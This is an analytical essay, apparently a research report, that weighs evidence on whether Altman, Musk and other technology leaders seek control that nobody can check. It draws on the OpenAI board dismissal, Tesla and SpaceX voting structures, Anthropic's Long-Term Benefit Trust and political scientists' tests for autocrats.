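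Musk also expected to provide most of the first round of investment, and people who do so often ask for control. Suppose that 80 percent of ambitious investors in this position would ask for an initial majority on the board, and 40 percent of unambitious ones. The likelihood ratio would be 2, so the request would raise a 10 percent estimate that an investor is ambitious to about 18 percent. These figures are guesses, but they show why the request alone should not convince anyone that an investor wants control that others could never take back.

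Musk's response to the "Honest Thoughts" email is also ambiguous. He could have addressed the founders' concern by offering to change the rule about new directors or accept fewer board seats, but he ended the talks and withheld his money. He may have been unwilling to fund a company he didn't control, or he may have thought, as he said at the time, that his partners were using his money to prepare a startup of their own.

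### Testing an exhibit that hurt OpenAI

Musk's lawyers relied heavily on Brockman's notes of 6 November 2017. Brockman wrote that "the true answer is that we want him out", and that they could not claim to be committed to the nonprofit. He added that if they became a "b-corp" (a for-profit company with a stated public purpose) three months later, "then it was a lie." He also thought it would be wrong to "steal the non-profit from him".

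Audience is less of a problem with these notes than with Musk's email, because Brockman wrote them for himself and had nobody to persuade. But they are harder to interpret, because he mixed his own thoughts with notes of what other people said. OpenAI had to mark Musk's remarks in a different colour, and a careless reader could easily attribute one man's words to the other.

The longer extract changes the meaning of some lines. Brockman was working out what he could truthfully tell Musk, who wanted him and Sutskever to commit to the nonprofit. He then thought they should tell Musk their concerns and say they wanted to see how fundraising went. OpenAI says the two men thought it would be deceptive to accept Musk's terms and then convert the company, so they never accepted them. It adds that they had already told Musk and his staff that they preferred a for-profit. The remark about stealing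 the nonprofit was also a reason not to convert it without Musk. The jury never reached the question of whether OpenAI later did something like that.

Even in context, the notes are fairly good evidence that Brockman worried about misleading Musk. He predicted in them that Musk's story would "correctly" be that his co-founders hadn't been honest with him about still wanting a for-profit without him. PC Gamer's reporter read the founders' messages to Musk from that December and found that they raised the idea far less forcefully than Brockman had in private. OpenAI's extract also has a gap of its own, marked by an ellipsis, directly after the prediction.

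Brockman's diary entries are much weaker evidence that he or Altman wanted to concentrate power than that he wanted Musk out. He believed Musk was seeking absolute control of AGI, which would have been a reason to remove him whether Brockman wanted control to be shared or wanted it for himself. OpenAI says his list of options began with a for-profit with an "appropriate control structure", followed by a well-funded nonprofit and then quitting to start something new. If he had written down who could overrule whom in that structure, we would know much more about what he wanted.

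## Resistance to oversight by a board

In 2017 OpenAI's founders argued about who should be able to overrule whom. In 2023 the board used its strongest power and dismissed Altman as chief executive. He returned to the job within days, and three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him left the board.

A board doesn't run an organisation from day to day. It hires a chief executive to do that, and he has to take its questions seriously because it can dismiss him. In an ordinary company, shareholders can replace directors who use this power badly. A nonprofit has no owners, so its board is usually the only body that can readily remove a chief executive who has abandoned its purpose. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, told the jury in Musk v. OpenAI that dismissal is appropriate in that situation, according to Piedmont Exedra. (Musk's lawyers paid him $1,500 an hour,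 but this is a conventional view of what nonprofit boards are for.)

Outsiders usually can't tell whether a leader who has never been overruled respects oversight. A dismissal is one of the few events that can show this, because the leader has to either accept the decision or overturn it.

### The board's powers and Sutskever's memos

Before November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board controlled the whole organization, including the for-profit company in which Microsoft had invested billions. Investors had no vote on the board. Three of its six members, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, worked at OpenAI, while Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo did not. Any four members could dismiss the chief executive.

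Sutskever had been considering removing Altman for at least a year. In an October 2025 deposition, reproduced in *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, he said it had not been feasible until several directors left and most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". If he was right, Altman's friendships with directors had protected him from the board for some time, regardless of its legal powers.

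The outside directors asked Sutskever for evidence, and he sent them a 52-page memo about Altman and a separate one about Brockman. *The New Yorker* later put the material at about 70 pages. The first memo accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against each other. Sutskever didn't show it to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear.

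The memo is weaker evidence than its length suggests, because much of it should count as one colleague's account rather than dozens of independent complaints. Most or all of the screenshots came from Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer. Sutskever wrote that Altman had been pushed out of Y Combinator, the start-up investor he used to run, for similar behaviour. Sutskever heard this from Murati, who had heard it from another executive, and he never checked it. He also didn't speak to Jason Kwon, the colleague whose opinion Altman had allegedly misrepresented. In the deposition, Sutskever said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

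### The dismissal and the return

On Friday 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. It also removed Brockman from the board, and he resigned as president. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, offered to set up an AI project for both men and anyone who followed them. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned. Sutskever signed too, and later testified that he did so to keep the company from being destroyed (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). On 21 November the board agreed to rehire Altman.

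Many employees admired Altman, but they also had money at stake. OpenAI had been arranging for them to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, and his dismissal put that sale at risk.

Accounts of Altman's own part differ. According to *The Mendocino Voice* (2026), he testified that he was angry and hurt and at first did not want to go back, but then became "willing to run back into the burning building". *The New Yorker* reported that he flew home on the day of the dismissal and set up what he called a "sort of government-in-exile". He told its reporters that his phone records showed more than 12 hours of calls a day. McCauley testified that other people had told the board that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup".

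Altman made his return conditional on the old board leaving, and he wanted a new one that was "stable" and "would work with me". The second phrase could describe a board that would do as he wished, or just one that would talk to him before dismissing him. *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reports him saying that he could have had a "much easier life" at Microsoft, but returned because he cared about the mission and the people. He would also have had a boss at Microsoft, so someone who wanted unchecked control would have made the same choice.

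Altman didn't get everything he asked for. D'Angelo stayed on the board, although he had voted to dismiss him. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, became chairman, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, also joined. Altman did not regain his seat until March 2024.

### What directors and executives said under oath

Toner testified that the directors had acted on "a pattern of behavior" rather than a single cause. The pattern concerned Altman's honesty and "his resistance of board oversight". Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial* also quotes her on "his manipulation of board processes". McCauley, too, described resistance to oversight and said the board doubted it could trust what Altman told it.

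Toner's best-known example, reported in Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media*, is that the board learned about the launch of ChatGPT from social media. Taylor and Summers replied in *The Economist* in May 2024 that ChatGPT was a research release built on a model that had been available for months. Few people expected it to become so popular, so Altman may have thought it too minor to mention.

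Altman's attempt to remove Toner from the board is more direct evidence of whether he accepted oversight. In October 2023 she published an article that criticised OpenAI and, as Sutskever recalled, praised Anthropic. Sutskever said in his deposition that he and Altman discussed asking her to leave, and that he, Sutskever, supported the idea at least once. Toner later said publicly that Altman had lied to other directors to push her out. A person familiar with Altman's view told *The New Yorker* in December 2023 that Altman admitted being "ham-fisted" about trying to remove a director but denied manipulating the board. A chief executive who tries to remove someone with the power to dismiss him is working against a check on himself. But a director who publicly praises a competitor also gives him an ordinary reason to want her gone, and Sutskever called the article "not far from obviously inappropriate".

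Murati testified that Altman told different people opposite things and undermined her. Futurism's *Under Oath* reported that she also said he had wrongly told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reported that she still wanted him to stay as chief executive and feared the company would fall apart. But Sutskever testified that he and Murati had discussed removing Altman "for a long time" (Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026)). Murati now runs a competing company, but her criticism is more credible because she did not use it to argue for his dismissal.

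Altman told the jury he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson". He refused to accept that the board had fired him for lying, and blamed miscommunication and a breakdown in trust. He said he was not trying to deceive the board and felt bad about the misunderstandings.

Most of this testimony concerns candour. An executive who keeps a board uninformed weakens its control over him. He might do this to escape oversight, but he might also do it to avoid arguments or to launch a product on time.

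### The law firm's review

OpenAI (2023) announced that Taylor and Summers had formed a committee that chose the law firm WilmerHale to review Altman's dismissal. The firm interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary in March 2024, when Altman rejoined the board with three new directors.

According to the summary, trust between Altman and the old board had broken down. The directors had acted within their "broad discretion", but Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". They had not acted out of concern about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. They had moved quickly, without a full inquiry or a chance for Altman to answer their concerns. Sutskever agreed in his deposition that the process was "rushed", and attributed this to the board's inexperience.

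WilmerHale found that Altman's conduct didn't require his dismissal, which leaves open whether the conduct justified it. It also found that the old board's public statement had accurately described the board's reasons. Either side can therefore quote the review, but its summary contains no finding on whether Altman wanted to escape oversight.

Taylor and Summers had joined the board as part of the agreement that brought Altman back, so they had a reason to want the matter settled. *The New Yorker* reported that the review produced no written report, only oral briefings. Altman said he believed every director who joined after his return had received them. A person with direct knowledge called this "an absolute, outright lie". OpenAI may have had an innocent reason to avoid a written report, since Musk or another opponent could have obtained one in a lawsuit. But without one, outsiders can't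 check the reasoning behind the conclusion that cleared Altman to return to the board.

### *The New Yorker* and Altman's earlier career

In April 2026, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published an investigation of Altman in *The New Yorker*, drawing on Sutskever's memos and on notes that Amodei kept while working at OpenAI. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) quotes their description of this material as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". They found no single conclusive piece of evidence in either collection.

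One episode quoted in Zvi's *OpenAI #16* concerns a clause in OpenAI's charter that committed the company to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first. Amodei had asked Altman to protect the clause, and Altman agreed. As a deal with Microsoft was closing, Amodei found a new provision that let Microsoft block OpenAI from merging with anyone. According to the article, Altman denied that the provision existed, so Amodei read it aloud and eventually made another colleague confirm it to Altman directly. Altman doesn't remember this. The notes also describe Altman accusing Amodei and his sister Daniela of plotting a coup, then denying that he had said so. Altman says he accused them only of "political behavior".

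Amodei wrote his notes during these disputes, but he had his own interests in them and now runs a rival company. According to Sutskever's memo, Amodei wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired. Sutskever also testified that on the weekend after the dismissal, Anthropic's leaders and OpenAI's board discussed a merger that would have put Anthropic's leaders in charge of OpenAI. He didn't know which side had approached the other. News reports at the time said that the board had approached Anthropic and that Amodei declined.

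Farrow and Marantz also reported that Altman, Brockman and Sutskever made a private agreement during the founders' negotiations: Altman would become chief executive, and would resign if the other two both thought he should. Altman disputed this description and said he took the post only because he was asked to. Brockman said the promise was informal and that Altman had volunteered it. If Brockman is right, the offer is some evidence that Altman did not then want unchecked control. But the board learned of the arrangement only later. The condition for resignation was not met in 2023, because Brockman sided with Altman.

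Most of the people the reporters spoke to thought Altman had "a relentless will to power". They had worked closely with him, so their opinion deserves some weight, but many had fallen out with him. Altman told the jury he was only trying to make safe AI and distribute it to humanity.

Similar complaints go back to his first company, Loopt, which made a location-sharing app. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in December 2023 that senior employees had twice urged Loopt's board to fire him for what they called deceptive and chaotic behaviour. The board kept him. When Musk's lawyer confronted him at the trial with complaints from former associates, including people from his earlier companies, he said he believed he was a truthful person.

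Altman then ran Y Combinator, and people disagree about how he left. Paul Graham, its co-founder, has denied that it fired him. Graham says Y Combinator told Altman in 2019 to choose between its presidency and running OpenAI full time, and he agreed to leave. If this is accurate, Altman accepted a limit set by people who could replace him, though he already had another organisation to run. The Loopt complaints suggest that the later complaints at OpenAI did not arise only from disputes with its board, but they concern his honesty and management more than a refusal to be overruled.

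### Who can dismiss Altman now

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed ending its nonprofit's control of the business. A for-profit public benefit corporation would run OpenAI, and the nonprofit would do charitable work. After talks with civic leaders and the attorneys general of California and Delaware, the board changed the plan. In a letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI (2025) wrote that the nonprofit would stay in control. The restructuring took effect in October 2025.

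California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out who appoints and removes the company's directors but does not mention the chief executive. Under ordinary corporate law, the directors hire and dismiss him. The main routes to removing or restraining Altman are therefore:

| Who | What they can do |
|---|---|
| The company's board | Dismiss him as the company's chief executive |
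| The nonprofit's board | Dismiss him from his post at the nonprofit, and replace company directors who refuse to act |
| The company's shareholders | Remove company directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of them in 12 months |
| The nonprofit's safety committee | Halt the release of a model, but not dismiss him |

The nonprofit owned 26 percent of the company after the restructuring. If votes are proportional to ownership, removing a director whom the nonprofit wanted to keep would take about 90 percent of the other shareholders' votes.

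The boards of OpenAI's nonprofit and its company have mostly the same members, so the nonprofit's board is less of a separate check than it looks. When the restructuring took effect, only one nonprofit director did not also sit on the company's board, according to *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a coalition that had opposed the original plan. The coalition argues that the nonprofit's power over the company would mean little if the shared directors put the company first. Most of the company's directors must be independent, but the board itself decides which ones qualify.

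At the time of the trial, Altman was chief executive of both bodies. Musk's lawyer asked Altman whether he would fire himself if he stepped out of line, and Altman eventually said, "I have no present intent of doing so." The answer sounds evasive, but the question was misleading because the other directors can outvote him.

The directors' legal power may still not work in practice. Altman called the old board's failed attempt to fire him a governance failure, and the restructuring did nothing to stop employees and investors from reversing another dismissal the same way.

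### How common it is to resist dismissal

Chief executives often make themselves hard to remove, which economists call entrenchment. In 1989, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny described how a manager can do this by steering the company into projects that are worth more under his leadership than under anyone else's. Employees who will leave with the chief executive also make him harder to remove, whether or not he cultivated their loyalty for this purpose.

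Lucian Taylor (2010) found that large American companies fired about 2 percent of their chief executives a year. His model could explain this low rate only if boards behaved as if a dismissal cost shareholders at least $200 million, and he attributed most of that cost to entrenchment. Legal protections for managers are also common. Lucian Bebchuk, Alma Cohen and Allen Ferrell (2009) studied six of them, including staggered boards, where shareholders can replace only some of the directors each year. More than half of the companies in their sample had a staggered board.

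Founders seem especially reluctant to give up the job of chief executive. Noam Wasserman studied 212 American start-ups and found that half of the founders were no longer chief executive when their company was three years old. He reported that four out of five founders were forced to step down, and that most were shocked when investors insisted.

None of these studies measured how many dismissed executives would fight if nearly all their staff supported them, but most probably would. Of the 1,000 invented leaders, 100 want unchecked control. Suppose that 95 percent of those 100 would fight a dismissal with that support, and so would 80 percent of the other 900. A leader who fights would then have about a 12 percent chance of wanting unchecked control, only slightly above the original 10 percent.

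We would learn more from what the winners do next. Suppose that 60 percent of the ambitious winners and 15 percent of the others then take away the board's power to dismiss them. The chance that a winner is ambitious would be about 35 percent among those who remove that power and 6 percent among the rest.

### Three explanations and what Altman did next

Altman may have fought the dismissal because he wanted control that nobody could check, because he thought these particular directors were wrong or incompetent, or because staff and investors pushed him to return. Any of these would explain why he came back and the old directors left, but each predicts different later events.

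| Explanation | What it predicts that the others do not | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| He wanted unchecked control | He would weaken even a board he respected, including where investors gained nothing | He gained no personal right to appoint directors, and left a safety committee that can halt releases |
| He thought the directors were wrong or incompetent | He would accept a more experienced board with the same powers, and welcome a full public account | More experienced directors joined, but OpenAI published only a summary of the review |
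| Staff and investors pushed him | He would not have returned without their pressure, and later changes would follow investors' wishes | He testified that he was reluctant at first, and investors wanted the restructuring |

The safety committee is the best evidence against the first explanation. Altman sat on it when OpenAI created it in May 2024, but left that September, when it became an independent committee of the board. The committee can stop a release even when the release is within OpenAI's risk thresholds, so by leaving he gave up a say in an important decision. He gave up less if the committee never uses this power against his wishes.

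The failed plan of December 2024 fits the third explanation best. Investors were pressing OpenAI for a conventional structure, and SoftBank could cut its planned investment if the company didn't restructure by the end of 2025. The plan would have removed the nonprofit's power over the company, which sounds like an attempt to escape a check, but it would also have left Altman answerable to directors whom shareholders could replace. A leader who mainly wanted to escape dismissal would have asked for some protection against those shareholders.

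The review and Sutskever both criticised how the old board acted, which supports the second explanation. The new directors had run or governed much larger organisations. But someone who believed a full inquiry would vindicate him should have wanted its findings published, unless lawyers advised against it.

The new board's independence is hard to judge from when its directors joined. Jeffrey Coles, Naveen Daniel and Lalitha Naveen (2014) found that boards monitor a chief executive less closely when more of the directors joined after he took the job. By March 2024, five of the six directors other than Altman had joined after he became chief executive, with D'Angelo the exception. But Toner had also joined after Altman became chief executive, and she voted to dismiss him.

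On balance, Altman's conduct since his return fits the second and third explanations somewhat better than the first. This is only weak reassurance, because a leader who knows his staff will reverse a dismissal has little need to abolish the board's power to dismiss him. Seeing the new board overrule him on something he cared about would be more informative. When OpenAI restructured, Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that he saw "no evidence of the nonprofit ever imposing its values on the for-profit". Directors may have done so in private, or may never have needed to, and an outsider can't distinguish either case from a board that always gives way.

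## Demands for personal voting control

Altman had no votes to protect him when OpenAI's board dismissed him, so he depended on employees and investors to get his job back. A leader with enough votes can choose the directors himself or deny them the power to dismiss him. A leader's requests for votes are fairly good evidence of what he wants, because he has to ask for a definite amount and lawyers write the result into documents that outsiders can read.

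### How ten-vote shares turn a minority stake into control

At most listed companies each share carries one vote. A chief executive with 20 percent of the votes has influence, but the other shareholders can outvote him. If holders of three-quarters of the shares vote, he casts 20 of every 75 votes, and his opponents need more than 37.5 of the other 55, or about 68 percent. If he had 25 percent, they could still win, but they would need more than 75 percent of the other votes cast.

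A veto lets a shareholder block a decision but not make one. If a merger needs the approval of two-thirds of all shares, anyone who owns more than a third can stop it. Control means having enough votes to elect most of the directors. That control is irrevocable if the directors and other shareholders have no procedure for ending it, however badly the leader behaves.

Founders usually get control through super-voting shares, which carry several votes each. Suppose a company has 1,000 shares. Its founder owns 100 with ten votes each, and other people own 900 with one vote each. He has 1,000 of the 1,900 votes, so 10 percent of the company gives him 53 percent of the votes. Under this arrangement, he needs just over one-eleventh of the company for a majority.

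### Musk's requests at Tesla

In January 2024 Musk wrote on X that he was uncomfortable making Tesla a leader in AI and robotics without about 25 percent of the votes. He owned about 13 percent of Tesla at the time, having sold many shares to pay for Twitter. He wanted enough votes "to be influential, but not so much that I can't be overturned". Otherwise, he wrote, he would prefer to build such products outside Tesla. This threat was credible because he had founded xAI the year before. He said he would be fine with super-voting shares, but understood that Tesla could not create them after going public.

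Elon Musk returned to the subject of his voting control on a Tesla earnings call in October 2025, while asking shareholders to approve a pay award worth up to $1 trillion. According to The Nightly's *Elon Musk claims Tesla's self-driving Optimus can solve world poverty*, he said he would not feel comfortable building a "robot army" without "at least a strong influence", and wanted a stake of at least 20 percent. Bloomberg's *Musk Hijacks Tesla Earnings Call to Vouch for His Pay Plan* (2025) reports that he wanted enough voting power to sway decisions, "but not so much that I can't be fired if I go insane."

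By "robot army", Musk meant Optimus, a humanoid robot that Tesla hopes to sell for ordinary work. At the shareholder meeting in November he described an army of robots that would perform surgery and end poverty, according to El Cronista's *Salario histórico*. The phrase is therefore weak evidence of ambition, although it sounds alarming, especially as Forethought's coup scenarios include military robots that obey one person. Musk's fear of losing his say over the robots is more informative, but he also had an enormous financial reason to argue for the award.

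Shareholders approved it with 75 percent of the votes cast. El Cronista reports that Tesla's move to Texas allowed Musk and his brother to vote their 16 percent. If every share was voted and both men voted in favour, holders of about 70 percent of the remaining shares did too. The figure would be somewhat smaller with a lower turnout. Musk had threatened to leave if the vote failed, and Tesla's chair, Robyn Denholm, and other senior figures warned investors that the company's future would be bleak without him. He therefore had more influence than his votes gave him.

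The award consists of about 424 million shares in 12 parts. To earn each part, Musk must meet operational targets and raise Tesla's market value to a set level, starting at $2 trillion and ending at $8.5 trillion. According to Mint's *Tesla sets December vote on Elon Musk's CEO role*, Tesla's corporate secretary votes the unearned shares in the same proportions as everybody else's, so they give Musk no extra votes.

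By October 2026 Musk had earned none of the 12 parts, but he already owned 19.8 percent of Tesla. Most of the increase came from a 2018 option award, which a Delaware judge had struck down and the state's supreme court reinstated. He exercised all of those options in June 2026, according to The Standard's *Tesla asks shareholders to re-elect Musk, Denholm and Straubel*. Tesla put his holding at 699.6 million shares in an ownership filing. This includes 286.4 million that he can already vote but will receive outright only if he stays in a leadership role until January 2028.

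If Elon Musk earned the whole 2025 award and sold nothing, and Tesla issued no other shares, he would own about 28 percent of the company. That is more than the 25 percent he asked for in 2024, but well short of a majority.

On 3 December 2026 Tesla shareholders re-elected Musk, Denholm and another director for three years and backed the executives' pay in an advisory vote. The Business Times' *Tesla chair steers clear of SpaceX deal at annual meeting* reports that CalPERS, the largest American public pension fund, opposed all three directors because it thought they were not independent enough of Musk. Norway's sovereign wealth fund opposed the pay but supported the directors. Tesla's board can still dismiss Musk, and the two funds evidently disagreed about whether these directors should make that decision.

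### The removal clause at SpaceX

SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, so Musk's rocket company now also develops advanced AI. The company set out its voting rules in *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a preliminary prospectus dated 3 June 2026. The public would buy Class A shares, which carry one vote each, while Musk would hold most of the Class B shares, which carry ten votes each.

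| Holder and class | Shares (millions) | Votes (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Musk, Class A | 849 | 849 |
| Musk, Class B | 5,219 | 52,191 |
| Everyone else, Class A | 6,531 | 6,531 |
| Everyone else, Class B | 477 | 4,766 |
| Musk's share of the total | 46.4% | 82.4% |

These figures leave out 350 million Class B shares that Musk could buy with options, which would raise his voting power to about 83 percent. They include about 1.3 billion shares that depend on performance and other conditions he has not yet met. He can vote those shares before he meets the conditions, whereas at Tesla he can't vote the shares in his 2025 award until he earns them.

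Two other rules protect Musk more than the ten votes do. Class B holders, voting by themselves, elect 51 percent of the directors as long as any Class B share exists. Only a majority of the Class B votes can remove Musk as chief executive, chairman or director. In the Miami Herald's *SpaceX filing grants Elon Musk unprecedented governance control*, Lucian Bebchuk of Harvard Law School called this removal clause "not common", because boards usually keep the formal power to dismiss a chief executive.

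Axios' *Musk declares himself CEO for life* (2026) explains that Class B shares generally turn into Class A shares when sold to anyone but Musk, which makes his position very durable. Other people own only 477 million Class B shares, so he can outvote them with just over 477 million, less than 4 percent of the company. In principle, he could sell almost all his other shares and still be the only person able to dismiss him.

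In *Corporate Governance Provisions in the Proposed Initial Public Offering* (2026), the Council of Institutional Investors asked SpaceX to give every share one vote or, failing that, to let the extra votes expire within seven years unless each class of shareholders voted to keep them. The prospectus contains no expiry date. SpaceX's bylaws also make it hard to challenge Musk by barring shareholders from bringing class actions and requiring them to hold 3 percent of the company, worth about $53 billion at the offering price, to sue on its behalf.

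### Removable at one company but not at the other

Musk said that Tesla should be able to remove him if he went insane, but SpaceX's charter does not provide for this. A clause allowing independent directors to remove him for incapacity would have been consistent with his remark and still left him in control of every ordinary dispute.

SpaceX is better evidence of Musk's preferences because he was freer to set the terms there. Tesla already had outside shareholders with equal votes, and he needed their approval for the award. At SpaceX he held 85.1 percent of the votes before the listing, so investors who disliked the terms could only decline to buy. His modest request at Tesla may have been all he wanted, or the most he thought he could get. His openness to super-voting shares in 2024 makes the second explanation somewhat more likely, although they could also have been a way to reach only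 25 percent.

The difference may have innocent explanations. Musk has run SpaceX for more than 20 years, and he may fear that shareholders would stop its plans for Mars, which could lose money for a long time. At Tesla he called two firms that advise shareholders "corporate terrorists" for opposing his pay, so he clearly worries about investors overruling him for what he considers bad reasons. He was also keeping control he already had, which many people would do without wanting more.

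Suppose, using invented numbers, that 50 percent of ambitious founders with this much freedom would make themselves impossible to remove, compared with 20 percent of unambitious ones. The likelihood ratio would be 2.5, which would raise a 10 percent estimate that a founder is ambitious to about 22 percent. Musk's 2017 terms for OpenAI are also evidence of ambition, but we can't simply multiply the two likelihood ratios, because a dislike of being overruled by investors could explain both pieces of evidence.

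Other SpaceX shareholders cannot take control of the company away from Musk. Regulators, courts and government customers can still constrain it, and wanting to be secure from removal at a company is a much smaller ambition than wanting to escape those checks too.

A merger of Tesla and SpaceX would provide more evidence. Denholm, who leads the Tesla committee considering a merger, told the December meeting that the two sides had not agreed on one. According to *Tesla, SpaceX yet to agree on mega merger* (2026), Musk says he has recused himself from the talks, but SpaceX says a deal would need his approval. He has backed an all-stock merger. SpaceX's June charter allows only Musk, his family and certain related entities to receive new Class B shares, so if SpaceX bought Tesla with stock, Tesla's shareholders could expect at most one vote per share. They could no longer elect a board able to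 dismiss him. Insisting on this arrangement would count heavily against Musk's claim to want only a strong influence over the robots, while accepting a combined board that could dismiss him would mean giving up protection he already has.

### Zuckerberg at Meta and the founders of Alphabet

Super-voting shares are common at American technology companies (Fortune, 2026), so having them does not distinguish Musk from many of his peers. Zuckerberg had about 61 percent of Meta's votes in 2025 with roughly 13 percent of its shares. Meta's board can formally dismiss him, but he could then replace the directors.

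In 2016 Facebook (now Meta) planned to issue non-voting shares so that Zuckerberg could give away most of his wealth while keeping control. Shareholders sued, and the company dropped the plan in September 2017, shortly before he was due to testify. He said the share price had risen enough for him to fund his philanthropy and keep control for 20 years or more anyway. Dropping the plan therefore did little to weaken his control, so it is weak evidence that he was willing to share power.

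In a leaked recording of a 2019 meeting, Zuckerberg told employees that without voting control he would have been fired several times. He was referring to episodes such as his refusal to sell Facebook to Yahoo in 2006, which turned out extremely well for shareholders. This is a good argument for letting a founder resist a premature sale, but a weaker one for control that lasts until he chooses to give it up, since the same votes would protect him if he were wrong.

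At Alphabet, Google's parent company, Larry Page and Sergey Brin together had slightly more than half of the votes in 2025. Neither had a majority alone, so each needed the other or outside shareholders to win a vote. They gave up their executive posts in 2019 but kept their super-voting shares, so job titles alone don't show who controls the company. Sundar Pichai, who succeeded Page as chief executive, has very few votes and could not stop them from having him replaced.

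### Business reasons for founder control

Founders usually defend extra votes by saying the votes let them invest for the long term without worrying about next quarter's profits. Page and Brin argued this when Google went public in 2004, and told new investors plainly that they would have little say in the company's strategy.

The research partly supports them. Martijn Cremers, Beni Lauterbach and Anete Pajuste found that companies with super-voting shares tended to be worth more than companies without them around the time they listed, but that the advantage faded over the following years. This fits the idea that a founder's vision is most valuable early on, and it supports putting an expiry date on super-voting shares, as the Council of Institutional Investors wants.

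Control can also harm shareholders when it greatly exceeds ownership. Ronald Masulis, Cong Wang and Fei Xie (2009) found that as the gap between insiders' votes and their financial stake widened, chief executives were paid more and were more likely to make acquisitions that destroyed value. Someone with most of the votes and a small part of the company bears little of the loss from a bad decision.

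Wasserman's 2017 study of American start-ups found that each additional degree of founder control (keeping the chief executive's job, or keeping control of the board) went with a valuation about 17 to 22 percent lower. Founders who turn down money to keep control must value control, but their reason could be pride in the product or distrust of investors rather than a desire for power. Founder control may also not be the cause of the lower valuations, since weaker companies are worth less and attract fewer investors who could demand control.

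None of these studies tested whether founders with super-voting shares go on to seek power outside their companies. They show that founders often have ordinary reasons to want control, so super-voting shares are fairly weak evidence of power ambitions. Those reasons explain a temporary voting majority much better than one with no time limit, or a rule that the board cannot dismiss the founder.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

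Giving up control is harder to fake than promising to share it. Anthropic announced in September 2023 that it had created a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees own no shares in the company themselves. The trust holds a special class of stock that lets the trustees elect some of the directors, starting with one of five and rising in stages to a majority. By April 2026, directors chosen by the trust held most of the seats. Unlike Musk at SpaceX, Amodei can therefore be fired by a board whose majority he did not elect.

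Anthropic's trust took power from investors as well as the founders, so a founder who feared investors more than trustees could have welcomed it. Anthropic also chose the first trustees, who choose their successors in consultation with the company, so management had some influence over who would oversee it.

Anthropic's shareholders can change the trust without the trustees' consent if a large enough majority agrees. The company said the required majority would grow as the trust gained power, but its announcement did not give the percentages. It reasonably described the rule as a safeguard in case an untested arrangement went wrong. But the rule could also let shareholders remove the trust's power just as the trustees used it. How easily they could do so depends on how the voting shares are divided among the founders, their allies and other shareholders.

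This makes the trust weaker evidence than an irrevocable surrender of control, which lowered the estimate from 10 percent to 1.4 percent in the earlier invented example. That example assumed that 5 percent of ambitious leaders would give up control irrevocably. If 20 percent would accept a trust that shareholders can amend, the estimate falls only to about 5 percent.

The trust has appointed directors, including Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings. As far as is publicly known, neither the trustees nor the directors they chose have overruled Anthropic's management on anything important. If they blocked a release that Amodei wanted, and he accepted the decision without asking shareholders to change the trust, outsiders would have much better evidence that he had given up control.

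## Warning signs in the words and conduct of heads of state

A company's charter determines who can dismiss its chief executive, and a constitution does much the same for a president. Political scientists have recorded how hundreds of elected leaders treated these limits, but nobody has comparable records for company founders. So for heads of state, we can check whether supposed warning signs really came before trouble.

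### The four-part test

Juan Linz, a Spanish political scientist who taught at Yale, studied how democracies die. In 1978 he proposed a "litmus test" for politicians who could not be relied on to defend democracy. Steven Levitsky and Daniel Ziblatt of Harvard turned it into four criteria in their book *How Democracies Die* (2018):

| Criterion | Examples of what to look for |
|---|---|
| Rejecting democratic rules | Suggests cancelling elections or violating the constitution, or refuses to accept credible results |
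| Denying opponents' legitimacy | Describes rivals as criminals, subversives or foreign agents |
| Tolerating violence | Has ties to militias, encourages mob attacks, praises political violence |
| Readiness to curtail civil liberties | Supports laws that restrict critics, threatens to prosecute them, praises repression |

These criteria concern how a politician treats the rules and people that could stop him, so they come much closer to measuring a wish for unchecked control than a count of power imagery does. But Levitsky told GZERO Media (2018) that "there's no perfect test to identify an autocrat."

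In a passage reproduced by Energy Skeptic, Levitsky and Ziblatt wrote that Donald Trump met all four criteria before his first inauguration. They thought Richard Nixon was the only other major-party candidate in a century who had met even one. The Durango Herald quotes their conclusion that Trump "followed the electoral authoritarian script during his first year", although they thought he had talked more than he had acted. Trump told reporters in August 2025, "I'm not a dictator."

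Levitsky and Ziblatt had pointed to Trump's suggestion in 2016 that he might not accept the election result. When he lost in 2020, he refused to concede and pressed officials to change the outcome. Prosecutors charged him in 2023 with conspiring to overturn the election. He pleaded not guilty and maintains that the election was stolen, and the prosecutors dropped the case after he won in 2024. Although this is only one case, it is better evidence for the test than the historical cases in the book, because Levitsky and Ziblatt made their judgement before they knew what Trump would do.

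### How often the signs came before democratic decline

Many politicians insult their opponents but never damage a court or an election, so the test can give false alarms. Medzihorsky and Lindberg (2023) applied a version of it to parties worldwide in *Walking the Talk* to find out how often this happens.

They used V-Party, a data set in which 665 country experts rated parties that won more than 5 percent of the vote in elections between 1970 and 2019. The experts judged how the party's leaders had behaved before each election:

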